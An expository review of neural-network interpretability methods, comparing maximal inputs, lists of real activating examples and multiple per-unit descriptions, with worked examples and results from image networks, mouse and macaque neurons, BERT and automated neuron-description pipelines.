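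*Curve Detectors*, which Cammarata co-wrote, describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1. Many of the images that most strongly activate it show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. But feature visualization produces curves, even when the researchers reward the search for producing varied images. The article treats this as evidence that curves cause the response. Simple drawings of curves, without other photographic detail, support this conclusion because they raised the activation by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

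Optimization also lets researchers answer questions that they can't answer with a fixed collection of images. For example, Olah and colleagues point out that they can work out how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well.

The weak point in the argument is regularization. A generator trained on photographs tends to put a face around the eye, because its training photographs rarely show an eye without one. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that weak regularization avoids misleading correlations, but that strong regularization, which produces more realistic images, risks bringing them back. The causal argument is therefore most convincing for the images that people find hardest to interpret. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, a study that searched for images to excite small regions of the brain, left out naturalistic constraints because they might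 make the images less faithful to the model.

Even a moderately regularized image can mislead. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose visualization looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Further visualizations, some without eyes, suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture and that the eyes were a correlated feature that optimization had failed to remove. Photographs that activated the neuron confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

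### Maximal images for living neurons

Neuroscientists have long described visual neurons by the images that excite them most, and they have borrowed activation maximization to find those images. But they cannot calculate the gradient of a living neuron's response, because they don't know its wiring in enough detail. Two experiments published in 2019 worked around this problem in different ways.

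In one experiment, neuroscientists showed 5,000 photographs to each of five mice while recording over 2,000 neurons per animal in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process images. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response, then ran activation maximization on the network for 150 neurons per mouse. On later days they showed the resulting images to the same mice. Many of the optimized images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas textbooks describe such neurons as preferring striped patches at a particular angle. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 neurons responded more strongly to their optimized image than to the best striped patch. For 114 of them, the optimized image also produced a stronger response than the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped and adjusted to match it.

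Living neurons also responded to the optimized images, which shows that the images were not just quirks of the artificial network. But the researchers had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted well, so the results may not hold for other neurons. This method of testing a model's optimized images on living neurons is called an inception loop. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later used it to find dissimilar images that excite the same neuron.

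Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that strongly excite a neuron without using a model of the neuron. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a later visual area where many neurons respond to faces and other complex objects. A generator network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images. The first generation had 40 images based on random grey textures. The researchers showed each image for a tenth of a second and counted the neuron's spikes. They then kept the ten lists whose images drew the most spikes and made 30 new lists by mixing and mutating the old ones. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

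Responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image drew the stronger response in 24 of them. Experiments on one neuron repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, that neuron responded most strongly to the faces and torsos of monkeys.

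Ponce and colleagues also checked whether the synthetic images could predict responses to new photographs. They sorted photographs into near, middle and far groups by how similar their representations in an artificial network were to that of a neuron's synthetic image. On average, the neurons responded most to the near group and less to the other two. This is good evidence that the images capture something general about a neuron, although comparing three broad groups is a coarse test.

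Real images can be hard to interpret on their own. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images whose subjects have little or nothing in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. One hypothesis is that the images share a visual detail that people miss when they look at whole objects. If so, an optimized image might isolate that detail.

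A later paper, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, calls images of this kind prototypes. But Ponce and colleagues suggest that neurons may respond to positions along abstract axes that distinguish objects, rather than to the objects themselves. The synthetic images might then lie further along an axis than anything a monkey normally sees. Ponce and colleagues also doubt that every neuron has a single best image.

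### A dimension or a preferred point

The formula for a simple unit shows the difference between an axis and a prototype. Take f(x) = ReLU(w · x + b) and allow only inputs of length at most r. The weighted sum w · x equals |w| times the projection of x onto w, which is how far x extends in the direction of w. The projection can't exceed the length of x, and it equals that length only if x points exactly along w. The maximal input is therefore

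x* = r · w/|w|

and its activation is ReLU(r|w| + b). All other inputs with the same projection as one another have the same activation, however much they differ in every other direction. If the input has 512 dimensions, the unit measures one of them and ignores the other 511.

For example, let the first number in x measure fur and the second measure eyes, and let f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5). The weights have length 5, so for inputs of length at most 2 the maximal input is (1.2, 1.6), with an activation of 5. Compare a unit whose activation falls with distance from the point p = (1.2, 1.6):

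g(x) = ReLU(5 − 5|x − p|)

| Input | Linear unit f | Distance-based unit g |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6), the maximal input | 5 | 5 |
| (0.9, 1.2), a weaker version of it | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1.7, 0.6), mostly fur | 2.5 | 0 |
| (2.4, 3.2), twice the maximal input | 15 | 0 |

The two units have the same maximal input within the allowed length. For g, that input, p, is a prototype in the sense of the psychologists' model, because every departure from it lowers the activation. For f, which is linear, (1.2, 1.6) is the maximal input only because the researchers stopped at length 2. The activation of f keeps rising in the same direction, so if they allow a length of 4, the maximal input moves to (2.4, 3.2).

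The maximal input also doesn't reveal the bias. Changing the linear unit's bias from −5 to 0 doesn't change x*, but the unit then responds to many inputs for which it previously output 0.

This geometry supports the causal argument but undermines the word "prototype". Any input consists of a part along w, which determines the unit's activation, and a part at right angles to w, which has no effect on it. The maximal input has only the first part, so it shows what the unit responds to without anything irrelevant, as defenders of the method want. But it is a mistake to treat this input as the centre of a cluster and assume that other inputs activate the unit because they resemble it overall.

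A maximal input can also combine things that rarely occur together. In one of the two possible networks behind the bridge unit, the activation is ReLU(9x₁ + 5x₂), where x₁ registers bridges over rivers and x₂ registers card games. If (x₁, x₂) has length at most 1, the maximal input is about (0.87, 0.49), with an activation of 10.3. A text matching that input would be about both a river crossing and a card game, and would activate the unit more than a clear example of either alone. A search restricted to ordinary passages would probably miss it and return passages about bridges over rivers.

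The formula is exact only for a unit's inputs from the previous layer. The network computes those inputs from pixels or words through many nonlinear steps, so the unit's activation can have several peaks as a function of the original image or text, as the searches on larger patches showed.

### Directions in language models

The activation of a direction v in a language model is v · h, where h is the vector of activations in a layer, so it is linear in h. Its maximal input within that layer is a longer copy of v. Finding this input requires no search, but researchers can't learn from it what v represents. To learn that, they have to find text that produces a large value of v · h. They can't adjust text in tiny steps as they can with pixels, because tokens are discrete, and some vectors h don't correspond to any possible text.

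The highest-scoring text found for a direction will contain much that the direction ignores. Suppose a direction measures how close a model is to refusing a request, and the highest-scoring text is a formal refusal to explain how to make a weapon. The weapon and the formal tone may contribute nothing to the score. "How close the model is to refusing" describes the direction better than "text like this one", and a full description should also cover low and negative values. Some neuroscientists already look at both ends of a neuron's range. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes optimizing both the most and the least exciting images for a neuron.

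In many language models, the case for a preferred point is somewhat stronger than the formula suggests, because the model rescales h to a nearly fixed length before passing it to the next layer. Among vectors of the same length, those with a larger projection onto v are always closer to the maximal input, so ranking them by activation is the same as ranking them by closeness to that point. But they may all be far from it. A cosine of 0.3 between h and v could be high for that direction, yet it means that only 9% of the squared length of h lies along v.

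Researchers can also choose to search for something more like a prototype. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found it helpful, when visualizing directions in InceptionV1, to multiply the usual score, v · h, by a power of the cosine of the angle between v and h. This favours inputs that contain the direction and little else. For example, if v has length 1, the usual score ranks a vector with a projection of 1.6 and a cosine of 0.82 above one with a projection of 1.5 and a cosine of 1. Multiplying each projection by its cosine gives 1.3 and 1.5, which reverses the order. The network still computes v · h, so the preference for purer inputs comes from the researchers.

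### Limits that the proponents accept

Olah and colleagues, who helped develop feature visualization, warn that optimization usually yields one extreme example, which may show only one facet of what a unit responds to, whereas a dataset contains varied examples at every level of activation. They found a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and took such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units to describe. They conclude that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and should be combined with other tools.

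*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found that people did not do much better with the images than without them.

*Curve Detectors* concludes that the neurons it studies detect curves, but it raises a more basic doubt about inferring a neuron's behavior from its maximal input. People who see a feature visualization tend to imagine that the neuron's activation falls gradually as images resemble the visualization less. The neuron might instead respond weakly to a second, unrelated kind of image, which the maximal input would not reveal. The article recommends looking at the neuron's responses to real images to see how it behaves in practice.

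## The case for a varied set of real examples

On the exemplar view, a varied set of real inputs, each with its activation, is itself the description of the feature, not just a check on what the maximal input suggests.

The main argument for this view is that overseers care about the inputs a network receives, and hardly any of these resemble a maximal input. For example, a moderator looking for card games will see ordinary sentences about cards, and hardly ever the mixture of river crossings and card games that might activate the bridge unit most.

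Real examples are also easy to check. Anyone with access to the network can run it once on a sentence and see whether the activation matches the list. One run will also confirm the activation of a synthetic image, but repeating the search that produced the image, with the same number of steps and the same restrictions, is much harder.

Finally, examples can convey something that nobody can name. Posner and Keele's participants learned to sort dot patterns for which they had no words. A reader of a good list of examples might similarly learn to recognize what activates a unit, even if the network relies on a distinction that has no name in any language. A single maximal input could also show what activates the unit, but the reader couldn't tell from it how much that can vary.

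### Choosing the examples

A unit may respond to millions of inputs in a dataset, but a reader has time for a few dozen at most. The simplest choice is the top k, the k inputs with the highest activations. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead draws at random from the 1,000 strongest, so that a few outliers don't dominate the list. A random draw from all the inputs that activate the unit would rarely include strong activations, because most are weak.

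Researchers get round this by sorting the activations into bands and drawing examples from each. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) drew 100 examples from 20 bands and gave each example in a band of n members a weight of 1/n^0.9. The band's total weight is therefore n × 1/n^0.9 = n^0.1, which is about 2.5 for a band of 10,000 members and about 1.3 for a band of 10. The larger band is only about twice as likely to supply each example drawn, although it has a thousand times as many members.

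A list can also include near misses, which resemble the activating inputs but leave the unit inactive. For the bridge unit, "The lorries crossed the Severn by the old ferry" and "After dinner the four of them played whist" both score 0. The table shows how the choice of sentences changes the description a careful reader would write.

| Choice | Sentences shown | Likely description |
|---|---|---|
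| Top five | Rivers: 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 | Bridges over rivers |
| One at each score | Rivers: 9, 8, 7, 6; cards: 5, 4 | River crossings and, more weakly, card games |
| One at each score, with near misses | The same six, plus the ferry and whist sentences at 0 | The word "bridge" is about to appear, in a text about rivers or cards |

Drawing from the top 1,000 might not help. If a larger collection had 1,500 sentences about river bridges and 300 about the card game that all scored lower, the top 1,000 would include none about the game. The third description also leaves some cases open, since a sentence about a dental bridge could still score 0 or 5. But near misses, like the border cases that Hart's method retains, show where the category ends.

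### Explain, simulate and score

Nobody can read examples for every unit in a large network, so researchers now give the examples to a language model, which writes a short text called an automated description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work follows. It used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

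Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the details. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and found the five with the highest activations for each neuron. In the "explain" step, GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and described in a few words what the neuron responds to. In the "simulate" step, GPT-4 saw only the description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations aᵢ and the simulated ones sᵢ:

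score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The choice of scoring text matters as much as the choice of examples. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that most neurons are active too rarely for random text to test them well, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of random and top-activating excerpts. Their more demanding test replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed, but it was too expensive for routine use.

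OpenAI's announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them.

A description can score high even if it omits something important. Suppose a simulator is given the description "bridges over rivers" and predicts the same positive score for all six river sentences and 0 for everything else. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with the bridge unit's real scores over the nine bridge sentences and 91 others that score 0. Adding the card game to the description raises the correlation only to 0.97. If the test text contains no sentences about cards, the incomplete description scores 0.99.

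Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a simulator that marks the word "stop" wherever it appears. This simulator can achieve a high correlation even if the unit responds to the word only in some contexts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions as claims that a neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates.

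### Automated description in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept the basic loop but changed the examples and the test. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed the describing model 40 examples of 32 tokens each and estimated that describing a million dictionary features would cost $200. They replaced simulation with cheaper tests. In detection, a model reads the description and decides whether the unit is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some words in the text are marked, and the model judges whether the unit is active on them. The tests used 100 texts that activate the unit, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that don't.

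The most recent pipelines combine several ways of choosing examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the describing model ten documents, grouped by how strongly they activate the unit, with a separate group for inactive ones. A model then uses the description to predict which group each of 50 other documents belongs to, so a description that ignores weak responses scores lower. *NeuronScope* (2026) generates eight candidate descriptions at a time, scores them on held-out text with a simulator trained for the purpose, and refines the best for up to five rounds. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the loop of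 describing and testing to networks that also process images.

More examples help a little. When Paulo and colleagues raised the number of examples from 10 to 40, median detection accuracy went from 0.71 to 0.74, and 60 examples did no better than 40. Descriptions assigned to the wrong units scored 0.51. Puri and colleagues measured how well a language model could use a description to write new texts that activate the unit. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.63 with 5 examples to 0.69 with 50 for neurons, and from 0.56 to 0.60 for dictionary features. Replacing the small Llama-3.2-3B with GPT-4o as the describing model made more difference, raising the score for dictionary features from 0.51 to 0.61.

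Variety also has a modest effect on average. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions had a median detection accuracy of 0.72 when based on top examples and 0.74 when based on examples from across the range. The difference in fuzzing was slightly larger (0.73 against 0.76 or 0.77), but descriptions based on top examples did better on another test, which measured how similar the description is to the texts. The differences for particular units can be large. One description based on top examples was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and had a detection accuracy of 0.74. Examples from the whole range showed that the unit also responded to "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting description reached 0.93.

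Variety can also make descriptions worse. Another unit responded most strongly to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the description based on its top examples had an accuracy of 0.89. Given examples from the whole range of responses, the describing model instead wrote about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and its description scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines top examples with a sample of the rest, which is a sensible compromise.

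### Exemplars and mere samples

The food unit illustrates a general problem with examples. They have many attributes, and only some of them matter. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that an example conveys something only if it refers to some of its attributes and leaves the others in the background. A paint company's sample card has a size, a shape and a colour, but customers know they can learn about the paint only from the colour. Someone who doesn't know how to read an example can learn the wrong thing from it.

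Later philosophical work applies this to explanations of image classifiers and distinguishes exemplars from samples. An exemplar, in this narrower sense, is an example chosen or designed to show the viewer which attributes matter. A sample also has those attributes, but it has so many others that the viewer has to guess which ones matter. For instance, a photograph of a robin may show an atypical one in a birch tree with several other birds around it. A field guide drawing shows a typical robin without the tree, perhaps with an arrow pointing to its red breast. The difference is one of degree, and a caption can turn a poor example into a good one.

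By this standard, an ordinary list of top-activating examples is a collection of samples. If a unit responds to a watermark that appears on many photographs of robins, a viewer will probably notice only the robins. The argument even favours feature visualization, because a synthetic image contains less irrelevant detail, at least when the regularization is weak. Real inputs therefore aren't enough to explain a unit, and researchers have to add something that directs the reader's attention to the relevant property.

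Near misses can do this. The ferry sentence differs from "The lorries crossed the Severn by the old bridge" in only one word, and the activation drops from 9 to 0, so the lorries and the Severn cannot be sufficient for the response. Such pairs provide the kind of causal evidence that defenders of the maximal input want from optimization, but with sentences that a person might write. A similar comparison for images would show a dog's face with and without the eyes. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which a language model runs such experiments. The model looks up the images that most activate a unit, generates or edits others, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

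Marking the active words helps less than one might expect. The bridge unit's activation peaks just before the word "bridge", so in the sentence about the Severn the marked word would be "old". Someone who took the marks literally might conclude that the unit responds to adjectives. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell from an activation which words caused it, because a transformer combines information from earlier in the text. Their method traces how much earlier tokens contributed to the activation and hides those that contributed little. If it worked perfectly on this sentence, it would keep "Severn" visible and might hide "lorries".

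### The same unit in four datasets

The most serious objection to describing units by examples comes from a BERT experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same unit can appear to encode quite different concepts depending on the dataset. They used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT turned each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of a neuron.

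Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three text sources, but that meaning differed between them. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset described events and began with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had used only one of these sources would have confidently described the neuron in a way that didn't fit the others.

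To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top examples for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, the top examples for one of 33 random directions, or random sentences (29 sets). The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

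There is no reason to expect a randomly chosen direction to represent anything, yet the top examples for random directions looked just as meaningful as those for neurons. A clear pattern in a unit's top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit encodes that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Third, people are quick to see patterns, and some of the annotators found far more than others. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 10% of sentences furthest from the rest, so it didn't depend on a few outliers.

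The obvious remedy is a wider collection of text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word, using examples from the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. The examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But according to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

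The BERT results suggest that pooling datasets would often leave one of them out of a neuron's top examples. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than any from the other, so the ten strongest sentences in the pooled data would all come from one dataset. Researchers who use a wider collection therefore also need to sample at every level of activation, or from each source separately.

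The objection is probably weaker for dictionary features than for the units in this experiment. A direction ranks every sentence in any dataset, so it always has a top ten, even where it measures nothing of interest. A dictionary feature is exactly 0 on most text. If it is never active in a dataset, researchers get an empty list instead of a misleading one, so they can at least see that a description is missing. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large dictionary were never active in 10 million tokens of one collection, compared with 1% for the Pile.

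Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some directions have a consistent meaning. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, and for these pairs a description based on one dataset would also fit the others.

### Companions and weak responses

Neither a wide collection of examples nor sampling at every level of activation removes correlations that hold everywhere, such as the one between dogs' eyes and dogs' faces. A description of the feature may therefore still name something that accompanies the cause of the response instead of the cause itself.

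The usual tests of a description often fail to detect this mistake. Paulo and colleagues note that most dictionary features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so randomly chosen inactive texts have almost nothing in common with the active ones. Both "rivers" and "bridges over rivers" would distinguish the bridge unit's top sentences from a page about income tax. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds a harder test, using texts on which the unit is inactive but a similar unit is active. For the bridge unit, these could include texts about ferries, which would show that "rivers" is too broad.

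Top examples also leave out weaker responses, as they do for the bridge unit. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions based on top examples were better at rejecting inactive texts, but their accuracy on active texts fell more steeply as activations got weaker. A test that uses only strong activations cannot detect this drop. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues make the same criticism in *Beyond Top Activations* of studies in which people judge descriptions. Most of these studies show the judges only the highest-activating inputs.

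Sampling the whole range solves the problem only for inputs that the collection contains. Suppose one sentence in a million is about the card game and researchers collect 10 million tokens, or about 500,000 sentences. The expected number of sentences about cards is 0.5, and the chance of finding none is about 60%. If there are none, no method of choosing examples can show that the unit responds to the card game, and the description will still be "bridges over rivers". A moderator who already suspects that the unit responds to cards can write a few sentences about them and run the network on those, but the list gives no reason to try.

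## The case for several descriptions per unit

A long enough list of examples can show that the bridge unit responds to both rivers and cards, but the reader has to sort the examples into groups. Some researchers instead give a unit a few short descriptions, one for each group of inputs that activates it. This is a compromise between a single maximal input and a long list, like psychological models that represent a category by several points rather than by all its members.

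The main argument for giving a unit several descriptions is that a single summary of two unrelated groups of inputs tends to be either incomplete or vague. If a unit activates on both river bridges and the card game bridge, "bridges over rivers" leaves out the card game, while "transport and leisure" also covers thousands of topics that leave the unit inactive. Two good descriptions joined with "or" would predict the activation just as well, but if they stay separate, researchers can test each one, and a moderator can use the one about cards and ignore the other.

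### Facets of an image unit

The idea comes from research on image networks, where activation maximization often produced muddled pictures with unnatural colours and repeated fragments of objects. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suspected that each picture combined several kinds of image, which they called facets. The output unit for "bell pepper", for example, has to respond to red and green peppers, whole or cut open.

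To visualize the facets separately, Nguyen and colleagues recorded 4,096 activations in a late layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training images of a class. They reduced these to two numbers per image and sorted the images into ten clusters with k-means, which places k points among the data, then repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest point and moves each point to the average of its items until the clusters stop changing. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximization from that blurry average instead of from noise.

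For "bell pepper", the different starting images produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", they produced images of rows of fruit and of the front of a shop.

Units in earlier layers were harder to interpret than these output units. One unit's visualization looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that most activated the unit also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may represent "something underwater", in which case one description would be enough. But they could not rule out that it mixes separate concepts, even after trying two other methods of tracing its response back to the image.

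*Feature Visualization* describes a way to get variety without sorting real images first. The computer optimizes several images together and subtracts a penalty for similarity between them:

Σ activation(xₐ) − λ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), with the second sum over all pairs of different images

Here Gₐ measures how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places in image a, which captures the image's textures but not its layout, and λ is the weight of the penalty. For one unit, this method produced images of several types of ball. But according to the article, the penalty can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes, and make the images differ in unnatural ways. A person would probably want footballs and tennis balls in separate images, but the method doesn't separate them so neatly.

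Different images also don't imply different meanings. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate this with the complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex. It responds to stripes at a particular angle and spacing, wherever the light and dark bars fall. In a standard model, two filters respond to stripes at position φ with strengths cos φ and sin φ, and the cell adds the squares:

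cos² φ + sin² φ = 1

The unit responds equally to stripes in every position. A varied set of maximal inputs would show stripes in many positions, but one description, "stripes at this angle and spacing, in any position", covers them all. A single maximal input would wrongly suggest that position matters.

Repeating the search may not correct that impression. Cadena and colleagues simulated a less perfect complex cell, which gave at least 80% of its maximum response at every position but responded most strongly at one. Four of six ordinary searches ended at that position.

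They therefore searched for images that were as different from one another as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. In one layer of the image network VGG-19, this at least doubled the distance between the two most similar images in a set, and for some units increased it up to a hundredfold. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so VGG-19 must have learned this tolerance. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position or angle. Separate descriptions of each of its images would include differences that don't affect the unit.

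### PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, applied the idea to language models. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. Choose 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
2. Convert each excerpt into a vector, using a separate model that gives similar texts similar vectors, and sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
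3. Show the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts in each cluster with the highest average activations, with the most active words in brackets. Ask it for a short label that describes what they have in common.
4. Ask Gemini to write ten new texts for each label, and compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts.

The main score in the last step is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than a random text does. A useless label scores about 0.5. Ten texts written for the label and 1,000 random ones make 10,000 pairs, so an AUC of 0.85 means that the text written for the label had the higher activation in 8,500 of them.

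Kopf and colleagues also measure how much the five labels differ by converting them into vectors and averaging the cosine similarity of the ten pairs. They treat a low average as a sign that the unit is polysemantic.

They tested about 60 units in each of four models and compared the labels with single descriptions from earlier work. The descriptions for GPT-2 XL came from Bills and colleagues, and those for the other three models came from a method that also considers how a unit affects the output.

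| Units | AUC of best label | AUC of average label | AUC of single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma dictionary features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best label did much better than the single description. But the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt of the same quality. In one control on GPT-2 XL, Kopf and colleagues replaced each unit's labels with labels written for other units. The best of the five still had an AUC of 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 for genuine single descriptions, while the average was 0.52. In another, they had Gemini label clusters of random sentences, and the best label scored 0.68 and the average 0.54.

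PRISM's labels for GPT-2 XL are clearly better than these controls, so they contain information about the units. Some of that information is in the labels other than the best one. If the best of five labels averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four must average 0.60. The same calculation for the labels taken from other units gives 0.49. But a typical PRISM label was about as good as a single description in GPT-2 XL and worse in the other three models.

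All five labels describe excerpts from the top 1%, so a text that matches any correct label should usually activate the unit more than a random text does, even though a unit may respond less strongly to some of its meanings than to others. An average of 0.65 suggests that many of the labels were wrong or too broad, or that Gemini's new texts lacked whatever had activated the unit in the originals.

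### A neuron that may have one meaning or several

The paper's main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns". Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to a highly diverse set of concepts.

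The labels alone don't show that the neuron needs several descriptions, because one sentence can fit all of them. "I spent a week in Rome and loved it" contains a time period, a personal experience and an indefinite article before a noun. The neuron might respond to only one of these, and the others might just be common in the same texts. To find out, researchers would need sentences that fit one label and not the others. "The bus holds 40 passengers" contains a quantity but no personal experience and no indefinite article. If the neuron responds to sentences like that one, and also to personal experiences without quantities or indefinite articles, it needs more than one description.

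PRISM can also indicate that one description is enough. For another unit, nearly all of Gemini's five labels mentioned units of time. One of the researchers labelled the same clusters without seeing Gemini's labels, and wrote "time measurements" for the same clusters that Gemini had linked to time. The researcher's ratings of how varied the clusters were also agreed well with the automatic score, but the comparison covered only six units.

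### Refining the descriptions with feedback

PRISM tests its labels but doesn't use the results to improve them. *NeuronScope*, published in January 2026, does, and it groups descriptions instead of texts. GPT-4o first drafts several broad descriptions from a neuron's top examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol is placed in comments". Another model converts the conditions into vectors. The clustering method HDBSCAN then groups vectors that lie close together, so researchers don't have to choose the number of groups beforehand, and leaves out isolated ones.

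The condition nearest the centre of each group serves as a first description. GPT-4o then rewrites it repeatedly, using a list of earlier versions and their simulation scores.

The researchers tested this on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 5, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.49 to 0.59 in Qwen3-4B. This is good evidence that feedback improves descriptions, but not that several descriptions are better than one, because both versions used the same groups and the paper gives no scores for a single description refined the same way.

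Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 descriptions in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but between 2.2 and 2.5 in those of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The count depends partly on how GPT-4o phrased its drafts, because two similarly worded conditions are enough to form a group. The difference therefore doesn't show that Llama's neurons have twice as many meanings.

Some of the resulting descriptions overlap heavily. One Llama neuron has three: the token "Rolla", the name of a town in Missouri; towns known for a particular institution or event; and towns anywhere in the world. The last includes the other two. For another neuron, three drafts became 16 conditions and then six descriptions. Three of the six are about the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in computer code, and none mentions calculation, the subject of the first draft.

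### How many descriptions a unit needs

Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand and said that how to find the true number of facets was an important open question. Nine years later, Kopf and colleagues also fixed the number and left the effect of changing it to future work.

Adding clusters improves the fit even when the inputs form no separate groups, so a better fit alone doesn't show that a unit needs several descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to one thing, and the inputs that activate it are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. With one cluster centred on 5, the average squared distance from an input to the centre of its cluster is 10²/12, or about 8.3. With five clusters that each cover a length of 2, it is 2²/12, or about 0.33. That is 25 times smaller, but the five clusters are arbitrary slices of a single group.

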